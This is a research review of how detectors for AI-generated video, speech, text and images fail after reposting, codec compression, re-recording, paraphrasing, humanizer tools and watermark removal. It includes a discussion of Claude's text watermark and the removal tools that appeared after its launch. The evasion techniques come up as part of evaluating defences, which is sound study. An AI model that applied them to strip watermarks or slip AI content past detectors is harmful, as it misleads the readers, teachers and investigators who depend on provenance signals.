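The choice of metric makes the gap look wider. Jiang and colleagues did not report how many fakes their detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate, so its AUC can't be compared directly with WaveRep's detection rate of 14%. On the reposted videos, D3 had the best AUC but was close to chance by that stricter measure.

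The choice of generator affects detection at least as much as reposting does. Jiang and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.97 for D3 on GenVideo, a collection of mostly older AI videos. D3 scored 0.69 on Liu, Luan and colleagues' videos, with or without reposting, and averaged 0.35, well below chance, on the five commercial generators in RA-Bench. D3 resists compression well, but that is of little use on generators whose motion doesn't differ from real motion in the way D3 is designed to detect.

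Videos from the same generator can be easy or hard to detect, depending on how someone uses it. Liang and colleagues had the generator Wan2.2 make the same scenes from text alone, from text and a real first frame, and from text with real first and last frames. The fine-tuned vision-language models flagged 71% of the videos made from text alone, 43% of those made with a first frame, and 28% of those made with both frames. By contrast, the conventional detectors did worst on the videos made from text alone, with an average AUC of 0.33. Results on text-made videos can therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will catch fakes built on a real photograph, even when the generator is the same.

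### Training on emulated platforms

Developers could train detectors on videos that platforms have already compressed, but collecting enough of them is slow because platforms limit automated uploads. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, instead emulate a platform's compression on their own computers. They upload a small set of videos, download the platform's copies and note how it resized them. For each original v and its shared copy s, they then look for the mildest compression that makes the file at least as small:

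ĉ = min{c : B(E(v, c)) ≤ B(s)}.

Here E(v, c) is the original video re-encoded at the platform's resolution with compression strength c, and B is the number of bits per second. The results are averaged for each resolution and can then be applied to any number of other videos. The estimates became stable with about 30 uploaded videos per resolution.

Researchers tested a method of emulating videos shared on social networks, using 1,000 authentic videos of faces and versions altered by five face-manipulation techniques. Four neural networks trained only on unshared videos missed many fakes that had been shared on Facebook or YouTube. Fine-tuning on emulated videos restored much of the lost detection, and for most manipulations it worked about as well as fine-tuning on real uploads. On Facebook, the networks recognised authentic videos about equally well whichever training they had received.

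For one manipulation on YouTube, the networks trained on emulated videos detected fewer fakes than those trained on real uploads, but they also wrongly flagged fewer real videos. A badly placed threshold could explain this, since the researchers used 0.5 throughout. When they repeated the experiment with uploads from 2025, the emulation worked well for BlueSky and less consistently for Facebook and YouTube, where upload limits left them fewer videos to measure.

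This is good evidence that training can restore detection performance lost to one known platform. It doesn't address unfamiliar generators, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of face manipulation. Montibeller and colleagues also didn't test videos that had passed through several platforms. Training on emulated chains of platforms is an obvious next step, and Liu, Luan and colleagues recommend training on re-encoded videos and testing on a separate collection. Such training can help only if some usable trace survives, and little of the kind of evidence WaveRep uses seems to remain after five passes.

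### What human viewers noticed

People did poorly on the reposted videos too. Liu, Luan and colleagues showed 22 of them, 12 fake and 10 authentic, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. Viewers caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 33% of the authentic clips. Their overall accuracy was 54.7%, while calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. The specialists did no better than the students, although 13 people are too few for a firm comparison.

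Compression may not be the main reason for the students' errors. They did best, at 65%, on the four clips chosen to represent compression, and worst, at 40%, on real clips that a generator had continued. The researchers had also cropped some videos and changed the speed of others to remove clues that might help a viewer. With so few clips, the differences between categories are only suggestive.

The human test on RA-Bench was much larger. Twenty trained reviewers judged nearly all the clips before any simulated sharing, with three reviewers per clip. They identified 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 23% of the authentic clips. Reviewers differed greatly in how suspicious they were, with one catching 19% of the fakes and another 88%. All of them found the commercial generators harder than the open-source ones. The two hardest were Kling, where they caught 45% of the fakes, and Seedance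 2.0, where they caught 41%.

Two more reviewers then looked at the fakes that all three had accepted, leaving 633 that all five people had judged real. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of ten general-purpose models on RA-Bench, caught 34% of these when asked for a simple verdict, compared with 50% for a similar mix of generators in the whole benchmark. The model and the reviewers therefore tended to miss the same videos, so a person checking what the model had passed would catch fewer of the remaining fakes than expected from their separate detection rates. The conventional detectors did about equally badly on both sets, with average AUCs of 0.48 and 0.50.

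## Synthetic speech after codecs and re-recording

Phone networks and messaging apps compress the speech they carry, so detectors often receive speech that a codec has already processed. Someone can also play a fake voice through a loudspeaker and re-record it, which takes no technical skill. Both can hide fake speech from a detector, but some newer codecs, which are built much like speech generators, mainly cause detectors to mistake genuine speech for fake.

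### What speech detectors measure

Many speech generators finish with a vocoder, a program that turns a compact description of the sound into a waveform. The description usually gives the strength of each band of frequencies but leaves out the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. The vocoder has to estimate the phase, and it can get both the phase and fine detail in the spectrum wrong. Some detectors measure these errors directly. Most recent ones start with a large pretrained speech model, such as WavLM or wav2vec 2.0, which turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a long list of numbers for a classifier.

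In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors built on WavLM. They calculated how much each moment of a recording contributed to the score, then listened to the most influential moments in 100 recordings. AASIST relied mostly on pauses and background sound, and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA relied on individual speech sounds, such as "s", and SLS relied on word endings and gaps in the spectrum. The three were about equally accurate, so detectors with similar test results can have quite different weaknesses.

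A phone line that samples sound 8,000 times a second can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of an "s" lies. Lossy codecs discard detail that listeners barely notice, and background noise fills the pauses. Playback through a loudspeaker changes the whole signal:

y(t) = Σₖ h(k) · x(t − k) + n(t).

Here x is the original sound, n is noise, and h describes how the loudspeaker, room and microphone respond to a single click. Each sample of the re-recording mixes many earlier samples of x, which blurs the vocoder's fine patterns. Re-recording also adds the acoustics of a real room, as in any genuine recording.

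### Equal error rate

Researchers who study fake speech usually report the equal error rate (EER). As an operator lowers a detector's threshold, it misses fewer fakes but raises more false alarms. The EER is the error rate at the threshold τ where the two match:

EER = miss rate(τ) = false-alarm rate(τ).

Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and a higher figure means that the detector tends to score genuine speech as more likely to be fake than synthetic speech. Even with an EER of 5%, most flagged calls will be genuine if only one call in 100 is fake.

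Finding this threshold requires knowing which test recordings are fake. In one experiment, Staněk and colleagues replaced most of WavLM's representation of each pause with the average for genuine silence. AASIST's EER rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, but at its old threshold it now accepted 99.99% of the fakes, because the scores had all shifted while still separating fake from genuine speech. This exact change can't be made to a sound file, since it takes place inside the detector, but it shows that EER can stay low even when the old threshold has become useless.

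### Noise, compression and phone lines

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors on 18 kinds of processing, focusing on versions whose estimated sound quality stayed acceptable. The test was easy before any processing, since all the speech was based on one speaker's recordings. Nine of the detectors had an EER below 1.3% on clean audio.

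Most of the detectors worked well on noisy audio. They did worse after changes to pitch or speed and after compression, especially by neural codecs. Sound quality was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. A short echo hardly lowered the estimated quality, but it cut the accuracy of a detector based on wav2vec 2.0 from 99% to 56%.

ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015, provides a harder test. Its organisers supply genuine and fake speech, and research teams submit their detectors' scores. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that detectors made only slightly more errors on speech compressed twice than on speech compressed once with OGG, and fewer than on speech compressed once with MP3 or M4A. The second compression harmed these detectors less than repeated reposting harmed some video detectors.

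The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, uses audiobook readings that nearly 2,000 volunteers recorded on their own equipment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a test set of about 139,000 genuine and 542,000 fake recordings, with 16 kinds of fake that were absent from the training data. They left some recordings uncompressed and put the rest, both genuine and fake, through one of 11 compression conditions. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) gives EERs for two versions of one detector, which differ in how its developers distorted the training speech:

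| Compression | Trained on compressed speech | Trained on speech distorted in another way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| MP3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Opus | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Opus, telephone band | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Encodec, a neural codec | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| MP3, then Encodec | 16.3% | 11.0% |

Training on compressed speech helped with most ordinary codecs, but the detector trained this way did worse on Encodec. In a second paper, *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report a similar order of difficulty across the whole competition. Encodec was the hardest condition, followed by codecs limited to the telephone band.

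They ranked entries by cost instead of EER:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted).

The factor of 1.9 comes from assuming that genuine speech is 19 times as common as fakes and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. A detector that accepts every recording has a weighted error of 1. Among the better-performing half of entries allowed to use pretrained speech models, the median weighted error was 0.26 for Encodec and below 0.2 for every other condition.

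These figures still use the best possible threshold for each detector. The entry in this group that performed best by that measure gave every recording the same verdict at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, while the threshold was set for a different scale. A simple conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem.

A detector's error rate can vary more with the kind of fake than with the codec. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports EERs of 2.9% to 4.5% across seven codec conditions, none of them Encodec, and 0.5% to 7.7% across different kinds of fake. Unfamiliar recordings can have an even larger effect. Four of the best ASVspoof 5 entries had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of that competition's speech, but 7% to 27% on five other collections.

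Some of the errors after compression are false alarms. Staněk and colleagues found that all three of their detectors confidently flagged heavily compressed genuine speech as fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) also traces its detector's errors on ASVspoof 5 to compressed genuine recordings, and the detector did identify nearly all the fakes. However, the paper states that the organisers compressed only the genuine speech, which contradicts the organisers' own description.

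### Laundered and re-recorded speech

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from twelve teams on speech from 13 generators and genuine audio from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls and old radio recordings. The teams had no access to the test recordings. The fakes were unprocessed in the first track and underwent ordinary processing, such as compression and resampling, in the second. In the third, the organisers laundered the fakes with background noise, reverberation, re-recording or all three. They chose these methods because they worked best against the organisers' own detectors.

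The most accurate team overall caught 79% of the unprocessed fakes, 67% of the processed ones and 39% of the laundered ones. It wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of genuine recordings. Its published accuracy implies that it caught about 32% of the fakes after re-recording alone. Another team caught 81% of the laundered fakes, but only by also flagging 79% of the genuine recordings.

Even the best team's results may be optimistic. Its balanced accuracy on unprocessed fakes rose from 52% to 87% over successive submissions, while the organisers returned scores for part of the test set. Someone running a detector on real calls seldom gets such feedback. The organisers also left the genuine recordings unchanged, so the challenge can't show how often detectors would flag genuine speech processed the same way.

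Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, re-recorded genuine and synthetic speech using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, six languages and four speech generators. The best detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. At a fixed threshold, it caught an average of 91% of the fakes before re-recording but only 55% afterward. It still accepted about 98% of the genuine recordings, so nearly all the added errors were missed fakes.

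Other training data can cause the opposite error. Müller and colleagues note that in some older collections the fakes have different background noise from the genuine speech. Detectors trained on these collections can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake, and then flag every re-recording, including those of genuine speech.

Added noise alone did not explain the missed fakes. When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files, accuracy on each generator's fakes changed by at most about three percentage points. But in the SAFE challenge, noise of similar strength was among the most damaging kinds of ordinary processing. The two tests used different detectors and recordings, so resistance to noise in one is weak evidence of resistance in the other.

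Re-recording is slow and can make the voice sound worse. Detection tended to be least accurate on the lowest-quality recordings, but the correlation was only moderate. A phone scammer may not need good sound, because people expect calls to be muffled.

### Codecs that rebuild speech

A neural audio codec has an encoder network that turns speech into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the sound. The encoder compares each moment of speech with a learned list of patterns and sends the number of the closest one. It can then use more lists, each describing what the earlier patterns missed. Choosing from a list of 1,024 patterns takes 10 bits. At 50 choices a second, that is 500 bits a second, compared with 256,000 for uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample.

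Some speech generators use the same kind of decoder as these codecs: a language model predicts the pattern numbers, and the decoder turns them into sound. A genuine call sent through such a codec can therefore carry traces similar to those in a fake made with it, much as photographs passed through an image autoencoder can resemble generated pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that vocoder traces may no longer reliably indicate a fake. ASVspoof 5 counts speech as fake only if it was synthesised or converted into another person's voice.

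An ordinary test compresses all the recordings, so its EER doesn't show whether the codec has changed the genuine speech or the fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated these effects with two further comparisons:

H₁ = EER(compressed genuine speech, original fakes)

H₂ = EER(original genuine speech, compressed fakes).

At low bit rates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech look fake (high H₁, low H₂). X-Codec, which is designed to preserve information about meaning, mainly hid fakes (low H₁, high H₂).

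This helps to explain why the best team in the SAFE challenge detected fakes more accurately after Encodec than after most other processing. Trapeznikov and colleagues concluded that some neural codecs did not significantly affect performance. But they had compressed only the fakes, as in H₂, so their test could not measure the many false alarms that the same codec can cause on genuine speech.

### Retraining detectors

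A detector's operator can retrain it without anyone else's cooperation. Müller and colleagues added the acoustics of their loudspeakers, rooms and microphones to the training speech, which lowered the equal error rate on re-recordings from 18.2% to 11%. Detection of re-recorded fakes rose from 55% to 68%, with no increase in false alarms. They took the acoustics from the test equipment, so the benefit might be smaller in an unfamiliar room.

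An operator can also clean up a recording before checking it. Li, Chen and Wei found that a commercial speech-enhancement program improved detection, mostly for noisy or MP3-compressed recordings. But Wang and colleagues warn that neural enhancement may leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those in synthetic speech.

In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tried to make a detector insensitive to neural codecs. They first tested seven existing detectors on three collections of speech compressed with seven of these codecs. The average equal error rate (EER) was 28.7%. Accuracy fell most for the three detectors trained partly on genuine speech that had been rebuilt by a codec and labelled as fake. The EER of one of these rose from 1% to 51% on the Fake-or-Real collection.

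They then trained a new detector on pairs of original and compressed recordings, both with the same label. Its training objective was

L = L_class + λ‖z − z′‖₁,

where L_class penalises wrong verdicts, and z and z′ are the detector's internal descriptions of the original and compressed versions. The second term penalises any difference between them. The average EER after neural compression was 12.8%, less than half that of the existing detectors. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained only on uncompressed speech, which averaged 24.1%. The table gives the EERs of these two versions.

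| Collection | Uncompressed: ordinary training | Uncompressed: paired training | Neural codecs: ordinary training | Neural codecs: paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3% | 18.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.4% | 2.2% | 41.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Fake-or-Real. On In-the-Wild, which contains real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet, paired training did not help on compressed speech and more than doubled the EER on uncompressed speech. The test used the same codecs as the training.

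A detector that ignores codec traces may also miss fakes made with a codec's decoder. Paired training raised the EER on one collection of such fakes from 22% to 31% but lowered it on another from 29% to 23%. The existing detector that had failed on compressed Fake-or-Real recordings had an EER below 4% on both collections. It relied on codec traces, which helped when all the genuine speech was uncompressed but hurt when some of it was compressed.

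### Changing the codec

Kim and colleagues added small networks to the codec DAC, increasing its size by less than 2%, and trained them to preserve both sound quality and the classifications of the detector AASIST. At 500 bits per second, AASIST's equal error rate (EER) fell from 63% to 14%. The EER also fell for two detectors not used in the training, from 46% to 15% and from 26% to 13%. Sound quality stayed close to that of a version trained only to improve the sound.

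The benefit may not carry over to all detectors. One of the two other detectors is a version of AASIST, and part of AASIST's design is based on the second, RawNet2. Kim and colleagues did not test detectors built on large pretrained speech models, and all their recordings came from ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes predate today's generators.

Codec developers would have to adopt this change, and phone networks and messaging apps would have to distribute it. Changing only the encoder recovered much of the lost accuracy, so updating the sender's software alone could help. But an evader who controls that software could keep an older codec or re-record the fake before sending it, so the new codec would mainly protect honest callers from false alarms.

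## AI-written text after paraphrasing

Images and recordings contain noise that can hide a trace, but text has almost none. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, calls text a very compressed medium because readers can notice nearly any change to a sentence. The exception is characters that look alike or are invisible, such as an unusual kind of space. Copying text also preserves its words, whereas a video loses detail each time a platform compresses it. Text detectors therefore have to rely on which words appear and how predictable they are, and an evader has to rewrite the text to change that.

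### Three kinds of text detector

Trained classifiers learn the patterns of AI prose from examples. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions two such patterns, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Many of these patterns seem to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often classified text from base models as overwhelmingly human. Training data may partly explain this. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, describe a detector from Pangram's developer and say they left base models out of its training.

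Likelihood-based detectors ask a language model how probable each word of a text was, given the words before it. If the probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n).

Some detectors use perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model. Language models mostly choose words they rate as likely, so low perplexity suggests AI text. If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their perplexity is 2.8. Replacing the last word with one that had a probability of 1/1,024 raises the perplexity to 11.3. Binoculars, a detector that uses perplexity, compares it with how unlikely one model's predictions are according to a second model, which keeps an unusual subject from making AI text look human.

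A watermark detector checks for a pattern that the generator put into its word choices. In one early scheme, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding few words to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists before each new word, then favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts.

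Rewriting quickly destroys this evidence. Suppose each list depends on the three preceding words, and a paraphraser keeps each word with a probability of 0.7. A green word still counts only if it and the three words before it are all kept, which has a probability of 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. About seven of the 30 extra green words remain, and a count of 107 is unremarkable. With one fixed list, about 21 would remain, which is still suspicious. But outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily, so designers have to balance robustness against secrecy, as Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) explain in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*.

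### Paraphrasers and humanizers

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues published DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and showed that its rewrites could preserve the meaning of AI text while largely evading detectors. Other researchers argued that year that detection has a theoretical limit. Companies then began selling "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get past detectors, mainly to students and marketers. The RAID benchmark, released in 2024, includes AI text altered by paraphrasing, synonym replacement, character-level changes and other attacks.

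Masrour and colleagues report that Binoculars, at a 5% false-positive rate, detected 80% of RAID's paraphrased texts but only 44% of texts altered by synonym replacement. A likely reason is that a synonym is often less probable than the word it replaces, which raises the perplexity, whereas a paraphrasing model again chooses probable words. In the tests in *VOW* (2026), by contrast, paraphrasing damaged watermarks far more than synonym replacement, which leaves more of the original sequence intact.

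Commercial detectors can be very accurate on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. But they can miss nearly all AI text that has been through a humanizer. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 642 research abstracts in three ways, then ran the results through one commercial humanizer. Pangram missed 97–98% of the humanized rewrites and GPTZero missed 96%. Before humanizing, Pangram had missed only 3% of the abstracts that the model wrote anew from the article, and GPTZero about 15%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015.

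But the same humanizer did badly on a public leaderboard analysed in *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), on which seven commercial detectors score the output of 11 humanizers. In October 2026, the detectors gave this humanizer's output an average probability of 13% of being human, the lowest of the 11, while the highest average was 96%. The leaderboard used different texts and may have used different detectors and settings, so neither result predicts how the humanizer will perform on another essay.

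### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

A paraphrase by a language model is itself AI text and can add its own traces. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made AI text easier to detect. Heavy rewriting cut one trained classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%, though many scores moved into the uncertain middle rather than the human range. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that plain paraphrasing raised the detection rates of two detectors. Paraphrasing guided by a detector cut the true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, by an average of 88% across eight detectors.

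Detection after paraphrasing also depends on who wrote the original. In *ARB*, at a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 94% of text straight from a language model and 83% after the same model had rewritten it. It caught only 15% of human texts that a model had rewritten, and FastDetectGPT showed the same pattern. A rewrite probably keeps much of the person's content and order of ideas, which are harder for a language model to predict. A teacher who allows students to polish their own work with AI might not count undetected rewrites of human text as misses.

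Wang and colleagues found that this problem was worse with newer models. They took 92 passages by US federal agencies, had language models restyle them as typical AI prose, and then humanized the results. On passages restyled by 2026 models, Binoculars and FastDetectGPT had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, meaning they tended to rate the AI versions as more human than the originals.

At a 5% false-positive rate, these two detectors and two trained classifiers caught 4–8% of all the restyled passages and 5–20% of the humanized ones. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, caught 73% and 57%, respectively. However, Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on the same 92 human passages they tested on. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals.

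### Detectors trained on rewritten text

Masrour and colleagues retrained their detector on a small amount of humanized text. They humanized both human and AI writing and kept the original labels, so the detector would learn to ignore the effects of humanizing. They then tested it on student essays, using the humanizers and paraphrasers they rated highest for quality.

| Detector | AI essays caught at 5% FPR | Humanized essays caught at 5% FPR | Humanized essays caught at default threshold | Human essays flagged at default threshold |
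|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Their detector, ordinary training | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Their detector, retrained | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At the default threshold, retraining seems to add 24 percentage points, but it also makes false alarms more than ten times as common. When both versions of the detector are set to a 5% false-positive rate, retraining adds less than three points. An operator could therefore have gained most of the benefit by lowering the original detector's threshold.

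The retrained detector also caught 93% of the output from a humanizer that Masrour and colleagues built specifically to defeat it, using the default threshold. However, they work for the company that sells the detector, and Karr and colleagues later found that a current Pangram model can miss nearly everything from one humanizer. Masrour and colleagues had rated that humanizer's output as poor in 2025, and they excluded such low-quality tools from the retraining because including them raised the false-positive rate to 6%. Both the detector and the humanizer have changed since then, so this exclusion may not be why Pangram failed.

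*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on 1.5 million texts, many already altered by the kinds of attack in RAID. On RAID's hidden test set, the classifier caught 96.6% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding more paraphrases to the training data did not improve the best version of the classifier. The result is strong for attacks like those in the training data, but most of that data came from generators current in 2023, and the test did not include commercial humanizers.

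Much of the classifier's resistance to character tricks came from a cleaning step before scoring, which replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones and deletes invisible characters. With this step, detection rates for the two kinds of attack rose from 11% and 1% to 97%. Cleaning works because these tricks leave the original words in place. No such step can undo a paraphrase, because many different originals could have produced the same sentence.

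### Watermarks after rewriting

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks text through the random choices a language model makes between suitable words. Masrour and colleagues used it to watermark 1,000 short texts and then paraphrased them with DIPPER. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of watermarked texts detected fell from 66.5% to 1.5%, and at a 5% false positive rate it fell from 87.6% to 5.4%. After paraphrasing, the detector flagged watermarked texts about as often as unwatermarked ones.

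In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. This was a poor test of the method, because the detector had found the watermark in only 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing. The loss may not always be so complete, since the paper also cites a 2025 result in which the detector still found the watermark in about half of texts after paraphrasing and in 23% after translation.

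Schäfer and colleagues tried to make a watermark survive rewriting by tying it to meaning. Before each word, their method changes the score of every likely candidate by

b = λ · tanh(γ√n · cos(w, c)),

where w and c are lists of n numbers that describe the candidate word and the preceding text, scrambled with a secret key. The constants λ and γ control the strength. Words with similar meanings get similar boosts, so replacing a word with a synonym can preserve some of the evidence. Of the watermarks they tested, this one was the easiest to detect after translation, and it was competitive with the others after paraphrasing.

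### Claude's watermark and the removal tools

The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. By 11 August, Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) had reported that new versions of Anthropic's Claude would watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which chooses between suitable next words with a secret key and the preceding words. For example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Short passages, factual statements and code offer fewer such choices, so they carry less of the watermark.

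Watermark removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's Claude update. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (13 August 2026), they often stripped metadata or hidden characters. Nobody could verify that they worked, because Anthropic had not released its detector. On 14 August, Anthropic explained that its text watermark adds no hidden characters, so deleting them cannot remove it. Stripping metadata does remove the signed label that Claude attaches to files, but that label is separate from the text watermark.

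Rewriting text affects a watermark embedded in its word choices. The developer of the most popular removal tool had admitted that its rewriting function did not work yet. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 19 August the tool also rewrote text, but without any guarantee that the watermark was gone.

Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark but says the result may arguably no longer be AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrites the text, but not if another language model does. A model with its own watermark would replace the old mark with a new one. However, people who run a model on their own computers can typically turn its watermark off, so the EU's rules can't guarantee that rewritten text carries a watermark.

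As of December 2026, Anthropic offers its watermark detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and educational institutions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Goedecke expects a free public checker would let evaders keep changing a text until it passed. Restricting access prevents this, but a writer accused because of a watermark may then be unable to check the result.

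### What rewriting costs the evader

Humanizers often change facts. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived in the leaderboard texts. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped at least one of these in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but even with quotes excluded, ten humanizers altered a number or name in at least a fifth of documents. The checking program wrongly reported some changes and missed others. For example, it missed a change from advice to rest two or three days before an event to advice to take it easy the day before.

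Such errors violate Böhme and Kirchner's semantic constraint, so a text that contains them is not a successful attack even if it passes a detector. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so their very high evasion rates may include abstracts whose meaning changed.

Evading detectors does not necessarily require more errors, though. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well the commercial humanizers evaded detection and how many details they preserved. An open model they tested on federal texts kept at least 97% of numbers and names but reworded most quotations.

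Paraphrasing usually makes the writing worse. Masrour and colleagues found invented citations and nonsensical phrases in the output of the worst humanizers. When they asked GPT-4o whether the original or the humanized text was more fluent, it chose the humanized text 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst. A marketer who publishes hundreds of blog posts may not mind the errors, but a student would have to check every sentence, which takes away some of the reason for using AI.

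### What detectors cost honest writers

People who use AI openly to improve their own writing may be more likely to be flagged than people who hide it. When Karr and colleagues had a language model refine human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero 38–49%. The researchers asked the model for better, more human-like prose, not just grammar corrections, so lighter proofreading may be flagged less often.

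Suppose students submit 650 essays written without AI, 300 refined with AI as the rules allow, and 50 written by AI and then humanized. At its rates for the older abstracts, Pangram would flag none of the unaided essays, about 193 of the refined ones and about one of the humanized ones. The rates may differ for student essays, but a detector that rarely flags unaided writing can still flag many students who follow the rules.

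Flag rates also varied by subject. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some authors may have used AI, so these flags are not confirmed errors. Long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference.

A watermark doesn't prove who wrote a text either. The developer of the popular removal tool objects that Claude's watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". Anthropic says the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If someone writes an essay in their own language and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word.

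## Invisible watermarks after cropping and regeneration

Images offer far more room for a watermark than text does, because a program can slightly change millions of pixel values without anyone noticing, while a text watermark can only use the choice of words. Unlike the traces that most image detectors look for, a watermark doesn't depend on flaws that developers may remove from the next generator. But people can try to erase it, and a faulty watermark detector can report it in images that never had it.

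### Counting matching bits

Most image watermarks carry a string of bits, and each bit read from an unmarked image should match by chance half the time. If M is the number of matches among n bits, the chance that an unmarked image has k or more is

P(M ≥ k) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The operator picks the smallest k that keeps this below the false-positive rate they can accept. For a string of 12 bits, there are 4,096 possible results:

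| Matches required, of 12 | Unmarked results that pass | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 11 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 79 | 1.9% |
| 9 | 299 | 7.3% |

To keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, an operator has to require at least 11 matching bits from a 12-bit watermark. If each bit has a 90% chance of being read correctly after processing, the detector will still identify 66% of marked images. If that chance falls to 65%, it will identify only 4%.

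Longer watermark strings tolerate more damage. With 100 bits, 63 matches are enough for a 1% false-positive rate. If bit errors are independent, a decoder that reads 65% of the bits correctly would then detect about 70% of marked images, while one that reads 53% correctly would detect about 3%. But more bits have to share the same pixels, so each one is usually fainter.

### Where the mark goes

The simplest method adds a faint pattern δ to a finished image x, so the published image is x + δ. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, describe Google's SynthID-Image as a system of this kind, in which one neural network adds the mark and another reads it. Such a system can mark the output of any generator, so other companies can adopt it. In *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), Full Fact used a SynthID mark to trace a fake picture of the British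 home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

Another method hides the mark in the grid of random numbers that a diffusion generator gradually turns into an image. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the grid has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes one such scheme. The operator draws the numbers as usual and keeps their sizes, but makes each one positive or negative according to a coded string. The grid looks random if the string does. To read the mark, the operator runs the generator approximately backwards from the finished image, which works fairly well even without the original prompt, and checks the signs.

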